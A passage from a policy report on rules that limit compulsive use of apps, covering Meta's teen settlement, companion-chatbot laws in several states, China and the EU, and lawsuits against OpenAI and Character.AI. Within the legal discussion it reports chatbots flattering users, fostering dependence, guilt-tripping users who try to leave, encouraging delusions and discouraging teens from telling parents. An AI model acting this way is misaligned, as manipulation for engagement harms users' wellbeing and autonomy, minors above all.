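The public will see only a summary of the auditor's reports. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute says in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

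### Why the deal depends on rivals

If only one company limits use, it may lose users to competitors without helping those users much. Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. Meta then caps Instagram at two hours a day, and the teenager spends 45 minutes of the lost hour on TikTok. Meta loses an hour of ads, TikTok gains 45 minutes, and the teenager's total use falls by only 15 minutes. If the extra time on TikTok becomes a habit, Meta may lose more than that hour.

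Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that teens restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an obvious interest in binding its competitors, but data on teenagers' phone use suggest that a limit on Meta alone would reach few of them. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) describes a study by Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and colleagues that applied the settlement's rules to past records of teens' app use. Meta's apps made up only 19.7 percent of the time these teens spent on the five biggest platforms.

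| | Rules on Meta's apps only | Rules on all five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teens who would reach the daily cap | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on heavy days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users the night block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use prevented on late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Hale calls these figures an outer limit. They show what the rules would have blocked, not what teenagers would have done instead.

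To draw in Meta's rivals, the settlement makes about $5 billion of the payment depend on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting equivalent limits, and on the most profitable of them making comparable payments. They could accept the limits through a settlement, a new law or an audited voluntary commitment. Meta's own rules would then tighten to one hour per app, with a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and would last ten years instead of five. If the rivals never accept the limits, Meta keeps the $5 billion.

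Even if every rival took part, each app would have a separate cap. A teenager could spend an hour a day on each of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, five hours in total, plus any time spent on messages and long videos. Sweden's deposit cap has the same weakness.

TikTok has made its own deal with Alabama. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's. TikTok will pay the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Under Meta's agreement, a state that gives a rival easier terms must offer Meta similar ones. Alabama's deal with TikTok could therefore let Meta ask for looser limits there, which is the opposite of the condition's purpose.

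Under the agreement, a new social media app with at least 5 million American teenage users could also become one of the companies that have to accept the limits. Products that are mainly AI chatbots are excluded, so the limits will still count as industry-wide under the settlement even if teenagers who reach the cap on Instagram start talking to a companion app instead.

### What critics say

Many critics object that the settlement limits how long teenagers use the apps without changing what makes the apps hard to stop using. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that it leaves infinite scroll in place. The privacy group EPIC says that Meta can still use behavioral data to learn how to keep people on its apps, and that teens still have to choose a feed without algorithmic recommendations. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, compares the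 cap to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day (Ortutay, 2026, *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*).

The comparison is too harsh for teenagers who would otherwise scroll for five hours, but the incentive that Béjar and EPIC describe remains. Most teens don't reach two hours a day on Meta's apps, and Meta still earns more when a teenager's average use rises from 40 minutes a day to 80. A New Mexico court instead set a monthly limit of 90 hours for under-18s, which averages three hours a day and leaves even more room for use to grow.

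Other critics think the settlement goes too far. Keller, who studies internet law, argues that it lets states obtain restrictions the First Amendment might forbid them to impose by law, and gives the people affected no chance to object. She has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* also lists worries that users will lose their privacy and anonymity under stronger age checks. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says the deal is imperfect but includes many protections the group has fought for.

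Nobody knows yet whether the limits work. The pauses are due in late December 2026, and the daily cap and night block are due by late February 2027. PPC Land expects the auditor's first public summary no sooner than the second half of 2027.

### Which limits would suit chatbots?

The right limit for a chatbot depends on how the company charges. The table shows how each type of limit would affect a company's revenue and costs.

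| | Flat fee | Metered tokens or credits | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on spending | No effect unless it blocks upgrades | Caps revenue from heavy users | No effect |
| Limit on time | Lowers serving costs, but may lower renewals | Lowers revenue | Lowers revenue |
| Duty to intervene | May lower renewals | Lowers revenue if it works | Lowers revenue if it works |

Spending limits suit companion apps that sell credits. In the earlier example of an app with a $10 fee and $5 credit packs, the app made a monthly profit of $38.80 from the 60-hour user and $19.60 from the 20-hour user. With a monthly spending limit of $20, it would make at most $19.60 from either user. If it let the 60-hour user continue for free after reaching the limit, it would make $18.80, with each free hour slightly reducing its profit. A software firm that pays by the token doesn't need this protection, so the limit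 should apply to individuals and not to business accounts.

A spending limit would not help someone who talks to a free chatbot all night. If the chatbot shows ads, a time limit would cut the revenue from that person's extra hours. On a flat-rate plan, a time limit would save the company money on computing, as existing usage caps do. A rule would need to stop the company from selling a way past the limit, as the gambling rules do when people have excluded themselves.

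Applying a time limit to everyone would be a bad idea, because it would restrict programmers who use a chatbot for work as well as people who use one compulsively. Limits for minors avoid most of that problem but depend on age checks, which children in China could evade by using an adult's account. A limit could also cover only romantic or role-play characters, but a general chatbot can play such a character too, so the company would have to recognize when a conversation had become romantic or turned into role-play.

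Users could also switch to another chatbot, including an open-weight model that they run on their own computer with no limit. People attached to a particular companion may be less likely to switch, since a rival app wouldn't have its memories or personality. A limit at a single companion app might therefore work better than a limit at a single social media app, but it might also cause more distress, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest.

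For adults, a shared self-exclusion register would be the easiest of these measures to justify. A person could block themselves from all participating companion apps with one request, and nobody would have to guess who was using a chatbot compulsively. But it would help only people who had already decided to stop, and the companies would need to verify identities to keep them from opening new accounts.

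A duty to intervene could reach the others however the company charges. It wouldn't need to restrict programmers, but the company would have to detect compulsive use, which it would sometimes get wrong, and then act against its own financial interest. Betway and Caesars already had such duties when they let VIPs lose large sums. Béjar has proposed requiring Meta to achieve independently measured results rather than add particular features. That approach would make the duty harder to satisfy with a reminder that users simply dismiss.

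Companies could test any of these limits before applying them widely. They could randomly give a limit to half of the heavy users who agree to take part, then compare the two groups' total use of all chatbots, their sleep and their ability to stop. Measuring use of only one app would make a limit look successful even if everyone had switched to a competitor.

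## What do laws and lawsuits require of chatbot companies?

American laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide. California's and New York's laws don't restrict how a company profits from heavy use. Starting January 1, 2027, Connecticut will ban several ways of prolonging minors' conversations. China already forbids companies from inducing dependence in users of any age. At least ten states have sued OpenAI or Character.AI. The latest suits allege that OpenAI fostered dependence on ChatGPT, but those claims haven't gone to trial.

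### American laws

The table compares three state laws with a bill in Congress.

| | Covers adults? | Limits features that prolong use? | Affects pricing or ads? | Demands data on use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (in force) | Yes, but break reminders are only for minors | No | No | Only the number of crisis referrals |
| New York's companion law (in force) | Yes | No | No | No |
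| Connecticut's SB 5 (companion rules start January 2027) | Yes, but the strictest rules are only for minors | For minors | Sellers must disclose plan limits, and companions can't press minors to buy things | No |
| Addictive Design Act (proposed) | No | Yes | Companies couldn't make minors pay to continue a chat | Yes, for some researchers |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. ChatGPT may fit that definition, since the law exempts only bots with narrow uses, such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

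If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also show a break reminder at least every three hours during continuous use. It would not have to show one to a teenager who chatted for two hours and fifty minutes every night, or about 85 hours a month.

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The report may contain only that number and the operator's protocols on suicide, so it won't show how long people use the chatbot or what they pay. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law doesn't forbid operators to encourage heavy use, so anyone suing over compulsive use would have to rely on another law.

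A March 2025 version of California's companion chatbot bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Those limits would have protected adults too, and outside auditors would have checked compliance. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill. The final law contains neither the limits nor the audits.

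New York's law has applied since November 2025. One section, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, once a day when they start and again every three hours. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break. It may help someone who believes that a companion is real, but people who can't stop writing stories with a chatbot presumably know that it's a machine. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis line.

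The law also defines AI companions narrowly, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* shows. It covers only those that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that did only two of these might not be covered, even if people talked to it for hours.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would ban many chatbot features for minors, including flattery. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus any profit the company made from it. Taking away the profit would act directly on the incentive to encourage compulsive use, but the state would first have to calculate that profit. Customers on a flat-rate plan don't pay per reply, so the state would have to estimate how many renewals the flattery caused.

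### Connecticut's limits on prolonging use

Connecticut enacted SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. It targets many of the designs that researchers have found in companion apps. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), operators will have to take measures to stop companions from prolonging minors' use through manipulative techniques such as:

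- acting lonely, guilty or distressed when the user wants to leave or cut down
- praising the user excessively
- building a romantic bond
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the user come back often
- asking for a gift or purchase as a condition of keeping the relationship

The last item limits one way that apps make money. An app will have to prevent its characters from telling a 15-year-old that they will leave unless the user buys them a present. The app can still sell presents from a menu, and its characters can still make the same threat to adults.

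Two phrases may weaken these rules. The rules cover the techniques only if they are "intended to extend interaction", but training can make a chatbot clingy without anyone at the company intending it. Operators also need only take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", which requires little if the whole industry does little. Only the attorney general can enforce the rules, so parents can't sue under them.

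Since October 2026, another part of SB 5 has required anyone who sells an AI subscription to disclose its usage limits in advance and say whether the company can tighten them later. This protects a programmer from paying for a plan whose limits then shrink, but it doesn't stop the company from offering a more expensive plan to someone who has just reached a limit.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) puts Connecticut among the stricter states because, like Washington and Georgia, it requires companies to tell minors every hour that they are talking to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also lists Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa as states writing rules for companion chatbots.

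### The bill in Congress

Representative Becca Balint introduced the Addictive Design Act in July 2026. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), the bill would bar companies from giving minors access to chatbots with features that increase compulsive use. These features include avatars, typing bubbles, memory of past conversations, chats that last more than two hours, and making users pay or engage further to continue.

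The rule on payment would stop a company from charging a 16-year-old to continue past a usage cap. The company might then drop the cap and show ads instead, although OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to minors. Typing bubbles are a strange target, since ordinary messaging apps have them too.

Companies could face penalties of up to $5,000 for each affected minor. Suppose a banned feature earns a company an extra $20 a year from each teenager through higher renewals. A 1 in 250 chance of the full penalty each year would cancel out that gain. A company that thought the chance was lower would expect to profit from breaking the law.

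The bill would also require companies to give data to researchers who receive grants under it, with penalties of up to $10 million for refusing. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, Balint will have to introduce it again.

### China, Europe and Australia

Five Chinese agencies published rules for human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules took effect on July 15, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. Just Security explains that companies may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. Companies must remind users of all ages to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives,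 and must build a minors' mode with time limits.

The ban on inducing dependence could reduce profit however a company charges. But officials will have to decide how much catering to users is excessive, and a company can't easily predict their decision. China's 2019 limits on video games also show that a strict rule may not measurably reduce heavy use.

The European Commission has proposed two laws, neither of which is in force. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

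The KIDS Act, proposed on September 17, 2026, covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companies would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Chatbots also couldn't normally use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations. Roeingh points out that a chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the night before could miss vital context, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. The proposal's article on chatbots doesn't expressly mention training, which could be a serious gap because Meta and Chai increased use largely through training.

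The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, 2026, would cover adults and allow fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies that sell virtual currencies would have to show what items cost in real money. If minors use the product, the currency would have to be off by default until a parent approves it. These rules target games but would probably also affect companion apps that sell credits.

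People would also be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reported the day before publication that a leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong use.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company that manipulated someone into staying for another hour could therefore break consumer law even if the chatbot was free.

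Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. Meta's optional break feature supports this, because the company expected almost all teens to ignore it. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that there is no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that a ban on whatever leads to "excessive" use could apply to books and television. That objection is stronger against a ban than against an off switch, because people can want fewer notifications without being addicted.

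Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 and the codes that Australia's online safety regulator registered in September 2025 mainly address harmful content, such as sexual or self-harm material that reaches children. They are poorly suited to regulating a companion chatbot that keeps someone talking late into the night without producing anything illegal or explicit.

### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe although the chatbot encouraged delusions and, in some cases, helped people plan violence or suicide. They cite some models' flattery and imitation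 of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence.

Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 partly supports the states' argument, since employees said that return visits had influenced the decision to release it. But that doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to become dependent.

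OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and reminds people to take breaks. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teens who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teens spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average could still include a small group of very heavy users. If 98 percent of teens used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 2 percent used it for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes, and the 2 percent would account for about a third of the total time.

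Because the states are suing over deception, they do not have to prove that ChatGPT is addictive, but they may also gain less if they win. OpenAI could stop making misleading claims about safety without changing the product. The states would need a court order or settlement that restricts the product's design, like the one they obtained from Meta, to change how much OpenAI earns from an extra hour of use.

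Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of putting profit ahead of children's safety. The company had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. The ban removes the incentive to prolong those chats, provided the company can identify minors, but it doesn't change the incentive to prolong chats with adults.

A mother had earlier brought a private lawsuit against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither Conway nor a jury decided whether the mother's allegations were true.

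On the day the eight states sued, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits against OpenAI on behalf of individuals, adding to a dozen earlier ones.

### Rules aimed at the incentive

A law could also target the way a company makes money from compulsive use, instead of what its chatbot says.

**Spending caps.** Companion apps that sell credits could respond to a monthly cap by raising their basic fee. Under a $20 cap, the app in the earlier example, which charges $10 a month plus $5 for each pack of credits, could drop the credits and charge everyone $20. It would then have no direct reason to prolong use, but people who had never bought credits would pay twice as much. A cap would affect ChatGPT subscriptions only if it were below $200 a month, and then it would probably affect many professionals.

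**A ban on paid intimacy** would stop an app from charging extra for affection or a romantic character. A company could get around it by including romance in a flat-fee general subscription, as xAI did with its character Ani. The ban could also backfire. If an app that charges $70 a year for a romantic partner had to offer one for free, it might turn to ads and start to earn more from longer conversations.

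Connecticut bans chatbots from telling users they will lose their companion unless they buy something, but the ban does not cover adults. A narrower rule would extend it to them. People could still pay for a companion they enjoy, and the company would lose only the money it makes from threats.

A law could require OpenAI's competitors to follow its rule against ads near emotional topics such as mental health. In the earlier example, a chatbot earns 6 cents an hour from ads and costs 2 cents an hour to run. Without ads, an hour of emotional conversation loses 2 cents. But an hour of ordinary conversation makes a profit of 4 cents, so the company still gains if the emotional hour leads to more than half an hour of ordinary conversation later.

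A stricter rule could bar all ads to a person for a month after an emotional conversation. To comply, the company would have to record which users had been upset, and many users would dislike that more than the ads. The European Commission's impact assessment favored a ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on ads in the Digital Fairness Act covers only minors and sensitive personal data.

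A ban on staff bonuses for the time users spend would cost companies little and apply however they charge. It would have mattered at Meta, which tied pay to such targets, according to a former director. But companies could switch to a related target. At an app that sells credits by the hour, a bonus for revenue would reward longer use just as well. OpenAI's problem in April 2025 involved thumbs-up ratings and return visits, not hours. Banning bonuses for all of these measures would leave product teams with few ways to show that people like their work, so it might be better to require that bonuses also depend on how many users regret the time they spent.

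A general duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google shows that a jury can already apply ordinary negligence law to app design. A statute could make the duty explicit for chatbots and let a regulator enforce it, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on injured people suing.

Whether such a duty changes a company's behavior depends on how much it would lose by helping someone cut down. Suppose 1 in 1,000 compulsive users wins $100,000 in damages each year, so the company's expected damages are $100 a year per compulsive user. The table uses the earlier invented prices to show how much the company loses if one of these users cuts back from 60 hours a month to 20.

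| Way of charging | Profit lost if the user cuts back | Expected damages if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | $230 a year | $100 a year |
| Flat $20 fee, serving cost of $0.10 an hour | $100 over the whole subscription | $167 over 20 months |
| Ads, serving cost of $0.02 an hour | $19 a year | $100 a year |

A duty of care would be enough to make the companies with flat fees and ads help this user, but the app that sells credits would still earn more by doing nothing unless it had to pay damages in about 1 in 400 cases. The duty would therefore work best with a spending cap for apps that sell credits.

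### Objections

Free speech is the biggest legal obstacle to these laws in the United States. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, which means the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. The EFF argued that SB 243's original ban on encouraging engagement would fail this test. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify the ban, especially for adults. Connecticut's rule against excessive praise could face the same challenge, because whether a reply breaks the rule depends on its content. A spending cap or a rule on bonuses would probably be easier to defend, because it regulates business conduct.

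Adults may also object that how they spend their evenings is their own business. Some people rely heavily on a companion chatbot and are content with that. A rule that forces every adult to stop after two hours would override their choice, while China's reminder only interrupts them. A ban on guilt-tripping people who try to leave seems easier to justify, because it protects the user's own decision to leave.

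Strict rules might also deprive people of support. DLA Piper (2026) warns that Connecticut's law may effectively ban chatbots for under-18s, because developers find it hard to prevent every forbidden reply. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a separate California bill. The warning is somewhat overstated, since Connecticut requires operators to take measures and doesn't demand perfect results. But a cautious company might still decide that teenagers aren't worth the legal risk, particularly if few of them pay. It might also respond to any mention of sadness with a hotline number, which would be little use to someone who wanted to talk about a bad day at school.

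Some rules would be expensive for small firms. A $50,000 yearly audit would cost Character.AI less than 0.2 percent of its estimated revenue, but it would take half the income of an app that earns $100,000 a year. The KIDS Act would exempt small companies from monitoring risks after launch. However, most companion apps are small, so a broad exemption would cover most of the apps, though not most of the spending. By Appfigures' estimate, the bottom 90 percent of them shared only about $13 million of app store spending in 2025. Legislators could exempt small firms from audits and still ban messages in which their characters beg users to stay.
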